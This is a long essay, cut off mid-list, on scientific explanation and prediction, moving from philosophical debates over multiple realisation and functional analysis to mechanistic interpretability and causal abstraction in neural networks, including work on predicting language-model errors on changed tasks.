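Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality alone can't show why an explanation should cite red rather than scarlet. Interventionists allow anything that can take at least two values to serve as a cause, including a variable with the values "scarlet card" and "cyan card". If a pigeon pecks only at red cards, changing the card from scarlet to cyan makes it stop. These two values match the two outcomes as neatly as "red" and "not red"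 do, so proportionality gives us no reason to prefer red.

A defender could favour red over scarlet by requiring a good variable to cover every way the effect could come about, but Franklin-Hall shows that this requirement goes too far. If the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates part of its brain, then a variable that combines all of these with "red card" covers more than "red card" alone. The requirement would therefore make the combined variable the better one.

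| When the pigeon pecks | Contrasting value | What the variable does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet card | Cyan card | Other colours, food, tickling, brain stimulation |
| Red card | Card of any other colour | Food, tickling, brain stimulation |
| Red card, food, tickling or brain stimulation | None of these | Conditions in which one of these fails, such as darkness for the card |
| Any complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck | Any other circumstances | Nothing |

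Scientists do not explain an event by listing alternative causes that could have produced it. Franklin-Hall points out that ecologists may explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. They don't cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake", although any of these could have caused the shortage.

The defender might also require *stability*, which is invariance under changes in background conditions. The red card works only if there is light and the pigeon's optic nerves are intact, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. The combined variable in the third row depends on all of these conditions, so it is less stable than red alone. But building the conditions into the variable gives the one in the last row, which is proportional, covers everything and never fails, yet is useless as an explanation.

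Franklin-Hall's argument shows that proportionality can select the right level only if we first restrict which properties may compete. She discusses two restrictions. One allows only "natural" properties, which relies heavily on a disputed idea in metaphysics. The other, from the philosopher John Campbell, favours properties that people can manipulate.

To use a property for prediction, we must also be able to tell that it is present before we know the outcome. We can see that a card is red before the pigeon reacts to it. But to know whether we are in one of the "circumstances in which the pigeon would peck", we would already have to know what the pigeon will do.

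This restriction excludes the last row of the table but not the third. Anyone can check for food or tickling in advance, and someone predicting whether the pigeon will peck should know about all four causes. The combined variable is a poor explanation of this morning's peck because it doesn't specify which of the four caused it. The most useful list of causes for prediction is therefore longer than the explanation of any one event.

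### Taking away what makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens also tries to reduce an explanation to what matters. He starts with an account of the causal process that is detailed enough to entail the outcome. He then removes as many details as he can, and makes the rest as general as he can, while the account still entails the outcome. He counts what is left as what made a difference.

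The method removes the peg's grain and colour from the explanation. It also removes the exact size, because any cube with sides over about 0.71 inches is too wide from corner to corner to pass through the round hole. Squareness is also more specific than necessary, since a wide enough triangular peg would get stuck too. This leaves something like "the peg was rigid and too wide for the hole".

This explanation is informative because we can measure the peg and the hole before trying one in the other, though it is close to the claim that the peg didn't go through because it didn't fit. It also supports more predictions than Putnam's explanation, because it covers triangular pegs as well as square ones.

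The method needs a rule for when to stop removing detail. We could make the account of the peg even less specific by changing it to "the peg was too wide, or someone had glued a plate over the hole", which still entails that the peg stays out. Strevens therefore requires the possibilities covered by the final description to involve similar causal processes. That would exclude the glued plate, as well as the combination of red cards, food and tickling.

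The rule creates a difficulty for anyone who also accepts Fodor's argument. Shell beads and cheques do not seem to work by similar physical processes, so the rule seems to exclude "money" too. Strevens could reply that the processes are similar at the level of what people want and expect, but then we need some other way to decide which similarities count.

### Jade

Kim (1992) argues in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that prediction also requires similarity between realisers. His example is jade, which people once took for a single mineral. It is actually two, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical structures.

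Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then learn from the records that every piece was jadeite. (Jadeite and nephrite also come in other colours, but this doesn't affect the argument.) These samples strongly support "jadeite is green", but Kim thinks they have nothing to do with whether nephrite is green. So although each sample was a piece of green jade, they don't support "jade is green" in the usual way, and "jade", like "grue", is not a safe word to use in this induction.

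Kim adds that allowing such inferences would let us support almost any claim. Every piece of green jadeite is also a green thing that is either jadeite or snow. If these pieces supported "everything that is jadeite or snow is green", they would also support "snow is green", which follows from it.

One objection is that we could make the same complaint about a good generalisation. Emeralds are all either African or non-African, so a critic might argue that we can't learn anything about other emeralds from African ones. Kim replies that we have reason to think the two groups are alike in the relevant way. Jadeite and nephrite, by contrast, differ in their microscopic structure, which determines many of a mineral's other properties. The problem is therefore combining things that are too unlike, rather than using the word "or".

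Kim then applies the argument to pain. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks we should not expect the same of Martians, whose pain has a very different physical basis. Functionalists generally agree that psychological regularities hold because of the physical processes that realise them. The regularity holds for people because of how the human brain is wired, and Martians are wired differently.

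If Kim is right, we should expect separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and Martian pain, and no single science of pain. He allows that the divisions might not follow species, because the physical basis of pain could change over time even within one organism. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, rejects his conclusion that multiple realisation would prevent psychological kinds from being proper scientific kinds.

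Functionalists might answer that pain is the single higher-order property of having some state with the right causes and effects. Kim replies that this only hides the variety among those states. If just three states meet the description, having a state that meets it is the same as having the first, the second or the third.

On this argument, "jade" is still useful for some predictions. The millions of green pieces are a good reason to expect that the next piece from the same mines will be green, because it will probably be jadeite too, but not that a piece from a nephrite mine will be.

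Even in Kim's example, we can infer some things about nephrite from jadeite. Both minerals are unusually hard to break because they consist of tightly interlocking crystals. Someone who knew that both have this structure, but had tested only jadeite, could reasonably predict that a nephrite carving would survive a knock. They would be wrong to assume that equal volumes of the two weigh the same, because 100 cubic centimetres of jadeite weighs about 330 grams and the same volume of nephrite about 295. Whether different realisers support induction therefore depends on whether they share the features that produce the effect we want to predict.

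### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). He accepted that we can't project from jadeite to nephrite, but denied that pain is like jade. On his view, being jade is just being jadeite or nephrite, whereas pain is a property in its own right, and the list of states that could realise it is open-ended.

Fodor then had to explain why we should prefer the law "pain leads to avoidance" to one that lists the states that realise pain, such as "states that are R₁ or R₂ or … lead to avoidance". In a passage that Bradley quotes, Fodor appeals to a rule of induction: "Prefer the strongest claim compatible with the evidence, all else equal". If we have studied only people and reptiles, a law that lists their states covers only them, while the law about pain also covers any other creature that feels pain.

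This explains why scientists would want to state a law about pain and test it on new creatures, but it doesn't answer Kim's question about evidence. "Jade is green" is also stronger than "jadeite is green" and compatible with millions of green samples, yet Fodor agreed that those samples don't justify it. We need a reason to think that all else is equal, which Kim doubts in the case of pain.

Fodor's reason was that the world seems to be full of stable large-scale patterns that arise from very different small-scale processes. He admitted he couldn't explain this, and asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, notes that Fodor wavers between two ideas of what makes the other sciences independent of physics, one about what we can know and the other about how the world is. Loewer finds the second immensely implausible.

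Bradley agrees with Fodor that we should prefer stronger claims, but thinks this counts against functional laws. He contrasts two ways to generalise from "cyanide causes death". We can omit some chemical detail and claim that all substances with a cyano group (a carbon atom bound to a nitrogen atom) cause death, which is stronger than the original claim. Or we can claim that poisons cause death, where "poison" means anything that causes disturbances in organisms. Bradley thinks this is weaker, because it follows largely from the meaning of "poison".

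His chemical example also shows the danger of preferring strong claims. The stronger claim would be more informative if it were true, but a common form of vitamin B12 in supplements contains a cyano group, and people take it every day without harm.

Bradley's objection is convincing for laws that only repeat a definition, but not all laws about functional properties do. Suppose we define pain as a state that injury typically causes and that typically leads to avoidance. Then "pain leads to avoidance" is barely informative. But the definition doesn't settle whether pains at random intervals cause anxiety, so a law that did would be informative. It would also face Kim's objection, because the definition gives us no reason to think Martians in pain become anxious.

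Some functionalists define mental states by everything a complete psychology says about them. On that view, a Martian whose random pains never made it anxious would not be in pain in our sense, so no Martian could be a counterexample to the law that random pain causes anxiety. But then we couldn't know that a Martian was in pain until we knew whether it became anxious, so the law couldn't help us predict the anxiety.

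### When the same property supports prediction

In Putnam's example, whether a peg fits in a hole depends on its rigidity and size, which oak and steel pegs can share despite their different atoms. We can check both properties before we try the peg in the hole. The properties that best explain why an oak peg got stuck therefore also let us predict what a steel one will do.

With other properties, different realisers may have the same effect because something selected them for it. An engineer who wants a machine to accept 24-millimetre coins might use rails or a beam of light. Either way, she will keep adjusting the design until the machine accepts the right coins, so we have good reason to expect both kinds of machine to treat an ordinary new coin alike. If pain evolved in Martians because it kept them away from injury, we also have some reason to expect their pain to lead to avoidance. We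 have much less reason to expect it to lead to anxiety, unless that helped them too.

Selection supports predictions mainly about the effects and conditions that it acted on. A clear plastic disc 24 millimetres across will rest on the rails and go into the cash box, but it may let the light through, so that the beam doesn't detect it. On the ferry, the rails may fail while the beam still works. "Sensitive to diameter" explains why both machines accept ordinary coins of the right size, but it doesn't let us predict either difference. Someone who had tested only one kind of machine might wrongly expect the other to behave the same way.

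A poisoning shows even more clearly that a property can explain an outcome without supporting every prediction about it. Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner because someone put cyanide in some of the wine glasses and arsenic in others. The best short explanation of why so many are ill is that someone poisoned the wine. Citing only cyanide would leave out the guests who drank arsenic. But a doctor who has just saved one guest with hydroxocobalamin, a drug that binds cyanide, can't infer that it will save the next without knowing which poison that guest drank.

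A lower-level property may also be the better guide when the system itself changes. "Smoking causes lung cancer" covers more existing cases than a claim about any single carcinogen. But if a manufacturer invented a cigarette whose smoke contained none of the known carcinogens, past death rates among smokers would be a poor guide to its effects, because those smokers had inhaled the known carcinogens. A chemist who knew which ingredients had caused the earlier cancers would expect fewer from the new cigarette, though she would still have to test its smoke for unidentified carcinogens.

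## Explaining a capacity by its parts

The chemist could predict something about the new cigarette because she knew which ingredients give smoke its power to cause cancer. She was explaining a power by what produces it. In a 1983 book, Cummins gave a general account of such explanations and distinguished them from explanations of events.

### Transition theories and property theories

A *transition theory* cites a cause to explain why a system changed from one state to another. A lump of salt disappeared at noon, for example, because someone dropped it into water. A *property theory* explains how a system comes to have a property, such as salt's solubility. *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* quotes Cummins's view that such a theory shows that anything with certain components, organised in a certain way, is "bound to have the target property". Salt consists of charged ions. Water molecules are slightly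 positive at one end and slightly negative at the other, so they can surround the ions and pull them apart, which dissolves the salt.

A property theory explains a property. It is easy to confuse with a property-level explanation, which uses a property to explain behaviour. For example, a property-level explanation might cite the coin acceptor's sensitivity to diameter, while the repairer's description of the slot and rails is a property theory of that sensitivity. The two don't compete, because they explain different things.

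Cummins argues in *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull* that citing a causal law is a good way to explain changes of state but not capacities. He thinks psychologists mainly need to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language.

A property theory can also help with prediction. Someone who knows only that salt dissolves in water has little idea what it will do in cooking oil. But if they also know that salt dissolves because the charged ends of water molecules pull its ions apart, they would correctly expect it to stay solid in oil, whose molecules have no strongly charged ends.

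### The assembly line

Cummins's method for explaining capacities is *functional analysis*. We break a capacity into simpler capacities and show that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. The organisation must be one we could set out in a program or flow chart.

Cummins illustrates this with an assembly line, which can make a complicated product because each station can do a simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. Suppose a line makes wooden stools. For each stool, the first station takes 2 minutes to cut the legs, the second 3 to drill the seat, the third 5 to glue the legs in, and the fourth 4 to paint the stool. The stations work at the same time, so the slowest one limits the line to one stool every 5 minutes, or 12 an hour.

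| Change to the line | Stools per hour | What we need to know to predict this |
|---|---|---|
| A second gluer works beside the first | 15 | The analysis, since painting is now the slowest task |
| A machine replaces the driller and takes just as long | 12 | The analysis |
| The weather turns damp | 7.5 | The analysis, and that damp makes this glue take 8 minutes |
| The air compressor fails | 0 | That the drill and the paint sprayer both run on compressed air |

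We can use the analysis to work out how a change in one station's capacity will affect the whole line, whereas someone who had only counted finished stools might have expected a second gluer to double the output. But we can't use it to predict which events will change a station's capacity. We also can't tell which stations will fail together, because a list of tasks doesn't show that two stations depend on the same compressor.

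Cummins thinks a functional analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, so that more of the explanation has to come from how they are organised. "The line makes stools because it has a stool-making capacity" completely fails this standard, as does "dormitive virtue".

On an assembly line, the simpler capacities belong to separate parts, but Cummins warns that in other systems they often don't. A cook's capacity to bake a cake breaks down into other capacities of the whole cook, such as reading the recipe and beating eggs. Someone who can multiply 27 by 32 on paper can multiply 2 by 7 and add 5 and 1, but as far as anyone knows, no part of her does only these calculations. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* therefore separates the question of which of a system's other capacities give it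 a particular capacity from the question of what the system is made of.

### Must the analysis name parts?

Cummins thought that an analysis must eventually reach capacities that we can explain by the system's structure. Otherwise we have no reason to think we have found how this particular system does the task. In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver made the stronger claim that functional analyses are *mechanism sketches*, descriptions of a mechanism that omit some of its structure. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing their argument, concludes that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

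*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* quotes a reason for tying capacities to parts. If a simpler capacity helps to explain the whole one, "specific components or specific configurations of components" must have it. Otherwise, the simpler capacity is an arbitrary slice of the whole one. For example, we could divide the 14 minutes of work on a stool into two 7-minute halves, but no station has the capacity to do the first half.

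Craver also worried that if the boxes in a psychologist's diagram don't correspond to real parts, the diagram either redescribes the behaviour or shows only one way a system might produce it.

Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, answers that we can test an analysis without finding any parts. If we explain a child's ability to divide by her abilities to copy numbers, multiply and subtract, we can check separately whether she has each of these. We can also use timing, as with the machines that multiply in different ways.

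*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana 2025) discusses an experiment in which Saul Sternberg used response times to study how people search their memory. Participants saw a list of digits and then a test digit, and had to indicate whether it was on the list. They took equally long whether or not it was, so Sternberg concluded that they check the whole list every time. If they stopped when they found a match, they should have answered faster when the digit was on the list, because with six digits they would check an average of 3.5 instead of all six.

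Suppose each check takes 40 milliseconds. We can then predict, without knowing anything about the brain, that adding a seventh digit to the list will add 40 milliseconds to the response time, whether or not the test digit is on the list. But people can't hold a list of fifty digits in mind after seeing it once, and we can't work out from "they check every digit" where the pattern will stop holding.

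Rumana accepts that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for explanations of why people took equally long whether or not the digit was there, rather than answering faster when it was. She thinks the argument is more plausible for explanations of everything about a single response, because those explanations would have to include the parts involved. But she adds that it may fail even there if a task is independent of the mechanism that performs it. In Sternberg's experiment, for example, the instructions determined which answers were correct, rather than anything inside the participants.

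### A model with an impossible part

Weiskopf's main examples are models whose components don't match separate parts of the brain. One, by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, is a seven-layer model of how people recognise objects. The first layer represents an object as a line drawing, and the next picks out features such as corners and axes of symmetry. Later layers use these to identify simple solid shapes, such as blocks and cones, and how they fit together. The last layer produces a guess about what the object is.

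Like people, the model recognises an object well when it changes size or position or appears as a mirror image, but less well when the picture is rotated. But Weiskopf doubts that each layer of the model corresponds to its own brain region, since one layer's work may be spread over several regions that also do other things.

In Hummel and Biederman's model, cells fire at the same moment to show which features belong to the same shape. The links that synchronise these cells can't match any part of the brain, because they carry signals infinitely fast. Hummel and Biederman knew that real connections can't do this, but they needed something to make the cells fire together, and distant regions of the brain do sometimes synchronise.

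Weiskopf thinks such a model can still explain how people recognise objects. How well it predicts behaviour in a new setting depends on what has changed. It may predict well how people will recognise a new object at an unusual size, but it would poorly predict the effects of a disease that slows signals between nerve cells, because no delay could affect the model's infinitely fast link.

Mechanists can accept some of this by loosening what they mean by "part". Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, allows a mechanism's components to be spread out and lack clear boundaries. On this view, a layer whose work involves many regions can still be a component, though the infinitely fast links can't. But if any organised set of causes counts as a mechanism, calling an explanation mechanistic doesn't rule out much. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for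 Explanatory Constraints*, complains that mechanists have not got far beyond the slogan "some explanations show how things work", because their requirements fail to exclude plainly inadequate explanations.

*Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Piccinini, reports that he considers a model without identified parts somewhat explanatory, but thinks that identifying them would add depth. This is close to Weiskopf's view, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call such models. That disagreement matters less for prediction than the fact that one part can support several capacities. For example, we couldn't predict from a list of a cook's capacities that if she broke her wrist, she would struggle to beat eggs, knead dough and lift a heavy tray.

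### How parts mark the limits of a regularity

Mechanists often cite *long-term potentiation*, a process involved in learning. When one nerve cell stimulates another at a high rate, the connection between them tends to become stronger and stay that way. Povich describes how this works:

1. The first cell releases a chemical, glutamate, which binds to two kinds of receptor on the second cell, called AMPA and NMDA receptors.
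2. The NMDA receptor opens a channel into the second cell, but a magnesium ion blocks it while that cell is inactive.
3. Frequent signals through the AMPA receptors activate the second cell, and the magnesium ion comes out.
4. Calcium flows in through the channel and sets off reactions that add more AMPA receptors, so later signals have a larger effect.

The regularity "frequent stimulation strengthens the connection" depends on each step, so we can work out where it should fail. A drug that blocks only the NMDA receptors should stop the strengthening, even though signals still get through the AMPA receptors. If experimenters remove the magnesium, or activate the second cell in some other way, less frequent stimulation should be enough. Experiments have confirmed all of these predictions. We would not have arrived at any of them from a record of how often frequent stimulation had worked in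 ordinary conditions.

Researchers can also use knowledge of the steps to decide where to compare one system with another, as in comparative process tracing.

Sometimes we can find a limit without knowing the parts. In another of Povich's examples, people move both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. At low speeds they can move them either in mirror image or in parallel, with both pointing left and then both right. As the metronome speeds up, people who started in parallel involuntarily switch to mirror image. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model describes this with the equation

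dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where φ is how far one finger is out of step with the other. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

Suppose the fingers are moving in parallel and slip slightly out of step, so that φ = π + ε, where ε is small. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, so

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

If b/a is more than 1/4, the right-hand side has the opposite sign to ε, so the slip shrinks and the fingers stay in parallel. If b/a is less than 1/4, the slip grows until the fingers switch to mirror-image movement. Near φ = 0 the same calculation gives −(a + 4b)ε, so with a and b positive, mirror-image movement is stable at every speed.

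The equation therefore includes the limit of the parallel pattern, though it has no terms for nerves or muscles. But it was built to fit a switch that experimenters had already seen. We couldn't predict from the equation alone what would happen if one hand were numb, because we would also need to know how numbness affects a and b.

### When knowing the parts is not enough

As with his falling leaf, Cummins thinks we can understand *chaotic* systems without being able to predict them, because tiny differences at the start soon become large. A double pendulum, for example, is one rod hanging from the end of another, but it swings wildly when released from high up. Suppose any error in our estimate of its angle grows tenfold every second. If we measure the starting angle to within a thousandth of a degree, our prediction will be wrong by up to a degree after three seconds. Measuring a thousand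 times more precisely would gain us only three more seconds. Yet anyone who has watched other pendulums can predict that this one will end up hanging still.

An unknown internal state can also prevent prediction, as with Cummins's simple computer. If the drill on the stool line breaks, the gluer can continue until she runs out of drilled seats. She can work for another 15 minutes if 3 seats are waiting, or for two and a half hours if 30 are. We couldn't predict how long she can continue from a complete description of the stations alone, because the number of waiting seats depends on what has happened that day.

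A third problem is that a description of parts may hold only under special conditions. Cummins points out that we understand many systems well under idealised conditions that rarely or never occur. Neuroscientists, for example, often study long-term potentiation in slices of brain kept alive in fluid. This fluid usually contains more calcium than the fluid in a living brain, and some patterns of stimulation that strengthen connections at the higher calcium level don't do so at natural levels. The steps in the process may be the same in slices and in living brains, but a rule about how much stimulation is enough in a slice may not hold in a living brain.

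### Neural networks as mechanisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex neural networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking what a network does into simpler functions, finding the structures that perform them and working out how those structures interact. Programmers choose a network's layers and connections, but training determines what the neurons do. The relevant parts may therefore be groups of neurons spread over several layers.

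Kästner and Crook contrast this with methods that explain one decision at a time, such as highlighting the part of a photograph that most affected a network's answer. They claim that researchers who know how a network's parts work together can better predict what the network will do with new inputs and in new surroundings.

Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back to the input. The structure has about 50,000 weights in five layers, but it works in a simple way. Early neurons detect short stretches of edge, and later ones combine these into lines and then curves.

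The neurons might have been detecting particular curved objects instead, so Olah and colleagues tested them with artificial curves and found that changes in colour or fill made no difference. One of the team then built a replacement, setting the connections by hand according to the method the team had described. It responded to images much as the original did.

This is strong evidence that they understood the curve detectors, and a good reason to expect the detectors to respond to curves that nobody has tried. But understanding this one part of the network isn't enough to predict which label InceptionV1 will give to a new photograph, because the label also depends on what later layers do with the curves.

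Kästner and Crook's other example is an error in the output of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. They write that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

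Knowing about these neurons gives researchers a reason to try putting a label on an apple, out of the countless odd things they could do to it. Someone who happened to photograph a labelled apple would have found the problem too. Researchers still have to test how often a label will cause CLIP to misclassify an object, and whether a small label is enough, because knowing about the neurons doesn't settle either question.

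In some ways a neural network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers can read and change every number inside it, so they don't have to guess its internal state as we had to guess the number of waiting seats. But they can't learn what the parts do just by reading the numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Kästner and Crook agree that nobody could investigate them one by one. They hope that the same structures will recur within a network and that researchers can automate some of the work.

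Some researchers also hope that what they learn about one network will apply to others, because systems that perform the same difficult task efficiently may tend towards similar solutions. If so, knowing the parts of one network could support predictions about another that nobody has examined. But as with jadeite and nephrite, researchers would first need evidence that the two networks share the structure that matters for the prediction.

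Kästner and Crook accept that knowing a network's parts isn't enough to predict all of its effects in a particular social setting. Those effects also depend on who uses the network and what they ask it to do, just as the output of the stool line depends on whether anyone delivers the wood.

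## Internal variables as a guide to new settings

Nobody knows what every weight in a large network does, but some predictions may not require that knowledge. Most calculations have intermediate results. For example, to decide whether a price lies between two limits, we can first check whether it is above the lower limit and then whether it is below the upper one. If researchers knew where a network holds such a result, they could check whether the network still computes it in a new setting, which might help them decide whether to trust the network's answer.

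Researchers first need to know when a simple description of a calculation is true of a network with millions or billions of weights. One standard is *causal abstraction*, in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the results of interventions on a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, which researchers have also applied to weather patterns and human brains. The paper argues that people who study neural networks should avoid "just-so" stories, which have nothing to do with what happens inside a model.

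### Two judgements that feed a third

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Psychologists sometimes show a child or an animal two pairs of pictures and test whether it can tell if the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of diamonds is like a pair of smiling faces, and a diamond with a circle is like a smiling face with a frowning one. Chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it.

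One way to do the task is to judge whether the two values in each pair are equal, then compare the two judgements. We can write this as a causal model, a set of variables and rules for computing their values. The inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. Otherwise, B₁, B₂ and C are each 0.

Geiger, Harding and Icard then give a network that does the same task. It has four inputs, X₁ to X₄, two layers of four neurons, and an output Y. The first layer computes

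h₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂), h₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁), h₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄), h₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)

where ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 if it isn't. Let d be h₁ + h₂, which is the size of the difference between X₁ and X₂, and let e be h₃ + h₄. The rest of the network then computes

Y = ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

A Y of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and a positive Y means that they aren't. When both pairs match, d and e are 0, so Y is 0. When neither matches, d and e are both 1, the expression in the outer brackets is −1.98, and Y is 0 again. This is why the 0.99 needs a minus sign. When only one pair matches, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

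B₁ corresponds to the neurons h₁ and h₂ together, not to any single neuron, because the two are equal only when the first pair matches. Similarly, B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄, and C corresponds to Y. Nothing in the simple model corresponds to the second layer.

For the simple model to be a causal abstraction of the network, it isn't enough that they give the same answers. They must also agree when someone changes a value partway through the calculation. The condition is

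τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the simple model and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the calculation has finished. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the simple model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. So we should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate what happens, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

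Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Only the first pair matches, so C is 0. If we set B₂ to 1 in the simple model, C changes to 1. We can do the same in the network by copying h₃ and h₄ from another run in which the second pair matched. Both are then 0, so e is 0 and Y falls from 0.01 to 0, which translates to C = 1. Copying values from one run into another is called an *interchange intervention*.

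The agreement holds for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for every number. If the first pair is 200 and 0 and the second is 1 and 0, neither pair matches, so the pairs are alike. But d is 200 and e is 1, so Y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network gives the wrong answer. It errs whenever neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The network still classifies each pair correctly and goes wrong only in comparing them. Someone who knew only the simple model, which leaves out the 0.99, would not have expected this.

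### When no group of neurons matches

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose these weights by hand. When researchers trained a network on a version of the task, they couldn't find separate groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, because each neuron contributed to several things at once.

The two variables could be found after a rotation. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If a network stores a result in the difference between two neurons, neither neuron's axis shows it, but an axis running diagonally between them does. In *distributed alignment search*, a program gradually adjusts a set of such axes, with the aim that swapping the values along them between two runs will change the output as the simple model implies. The share of swaps that have the right result is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

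A rotation is a very restricted kind of *mapping* from the network to the simple model. If we allow more complicated mappings, we may find variables that a rotation would miss, but we may also start to find variables everywhere.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if mappings are unrestricted and some fairly weak conditions hold, then for any network that does a task correctly and any algorithm for that task, some mapping makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. One condition is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Another is that, in every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it. The network also needs enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps, and it must be possible in principle to number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts.

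Roughly, the proof works because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Each input produces distinct activations at every layer, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the activations. It can then compute what the algorithm would output after a given intervention, and supply activations that lead to that output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

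Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They took a small network with random weights, untrained on the same-or-different task, and used a complicated mapping to match it to the algorithm with two judgements at over 80% accuracy. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm for this task uses the order of the names to choose one. Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, and less exactly to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

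If nearly any network implements nearly any algorithm, we can't predict much from knowing that a network implements a particular one. But a further result suggests a way around this problem. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Rotations were also more informative than complicated mappings. In the largest model they tested, a complicated mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training, whereas a rotation fitted nearly as well only once the model had learned the task.

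### Which abstractions explain

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They still count a network as implementing an algorithm under any mapping, because even a very contrived mapping specifies how to intervene on the network to get the results the algorithm implies. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour well. They think a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do in other cases or after more training.

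They illustrate the difference with a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit also records whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use this record. We can still map the circuit onto the model with two judgements. The final answer is 1 exactly when the two judgements agree, so the recorded judgement and the final answer together determine the other judgement. But there is no simple way to set the first judgement to 0, because we would have to override the record and also rewire the part that produces the answer. Many people would deny that this circuit really compares two judgements.

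Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she does it by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she fails, we should conclude that her judgement of sameness was limited to certain kinds of picture. A child who had learned the right answer for each combination of shapes and faces would have no basis for choosing an answer when she saw the arrows.

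Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that an algorithm is a good guide to new inputs if its variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". This seems right, but it doesn't settle which mappings meet the condition. One partial reason they give for favouring rotations is that the later layers of a network can easily use information that lies along a fixed axis. They also mention small networks that store sequences in ways a rotation can't reveal, though they knew of no proven case in a large language model. Researchers therefore have to test whether variables found using rotations are useful for prediction.

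### Checking an answer from the inside

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, and chose five tasks that it usually did well. They then changed each task in two ways that should not change the correct answer.

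| Task | Correct response | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Chinese names | New wording |
| Prices | Decide whether a price lies between two limits | Different currency | Typing errors |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Japanese labels | Unusual examples in the prompt |
| Exam | Choose the right option in a multiple-choice question | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | An extra option stating that the correct answer is A |
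| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction not to reveal which book a passage is from | Longer passages | New wording |

The model made more mistakes after every change. In the names task, for example, new wording reduced its accuracy from 98% to 71%. Huang and colleagues wanted to predict which answers were right.

They used *AUC-ROC* to compare methods that give each answer a score. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

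The methods belong to three families. The first uses *output confidence*, the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. It relies on the regularity that models tend to be right when this probability is high. The second uses internal features regardless of what they do in the calculation. Researchers train a *probe*, a simple formula that takes activations from some point in the model and estimates whether the answer is right. The third uses internal features that researchers have already shown to play a causal role in the task.

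The best method from this last family was *counterfactual simulation*. In the names task it works as follows:

1. Researchers start with a simple causal model of the task. Here, the language model first works out whether the name that occurs only once came first or second, and then gives the name in that position.
2. Using prompts that the language model answered correctly, they search for the place where it holds the value "first" or "second". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found this in layers 9 to 12, at the point where the repeated name occurs for the second time.
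3. They run the language model on a new prompt and record its answer, along with the activations at that place.
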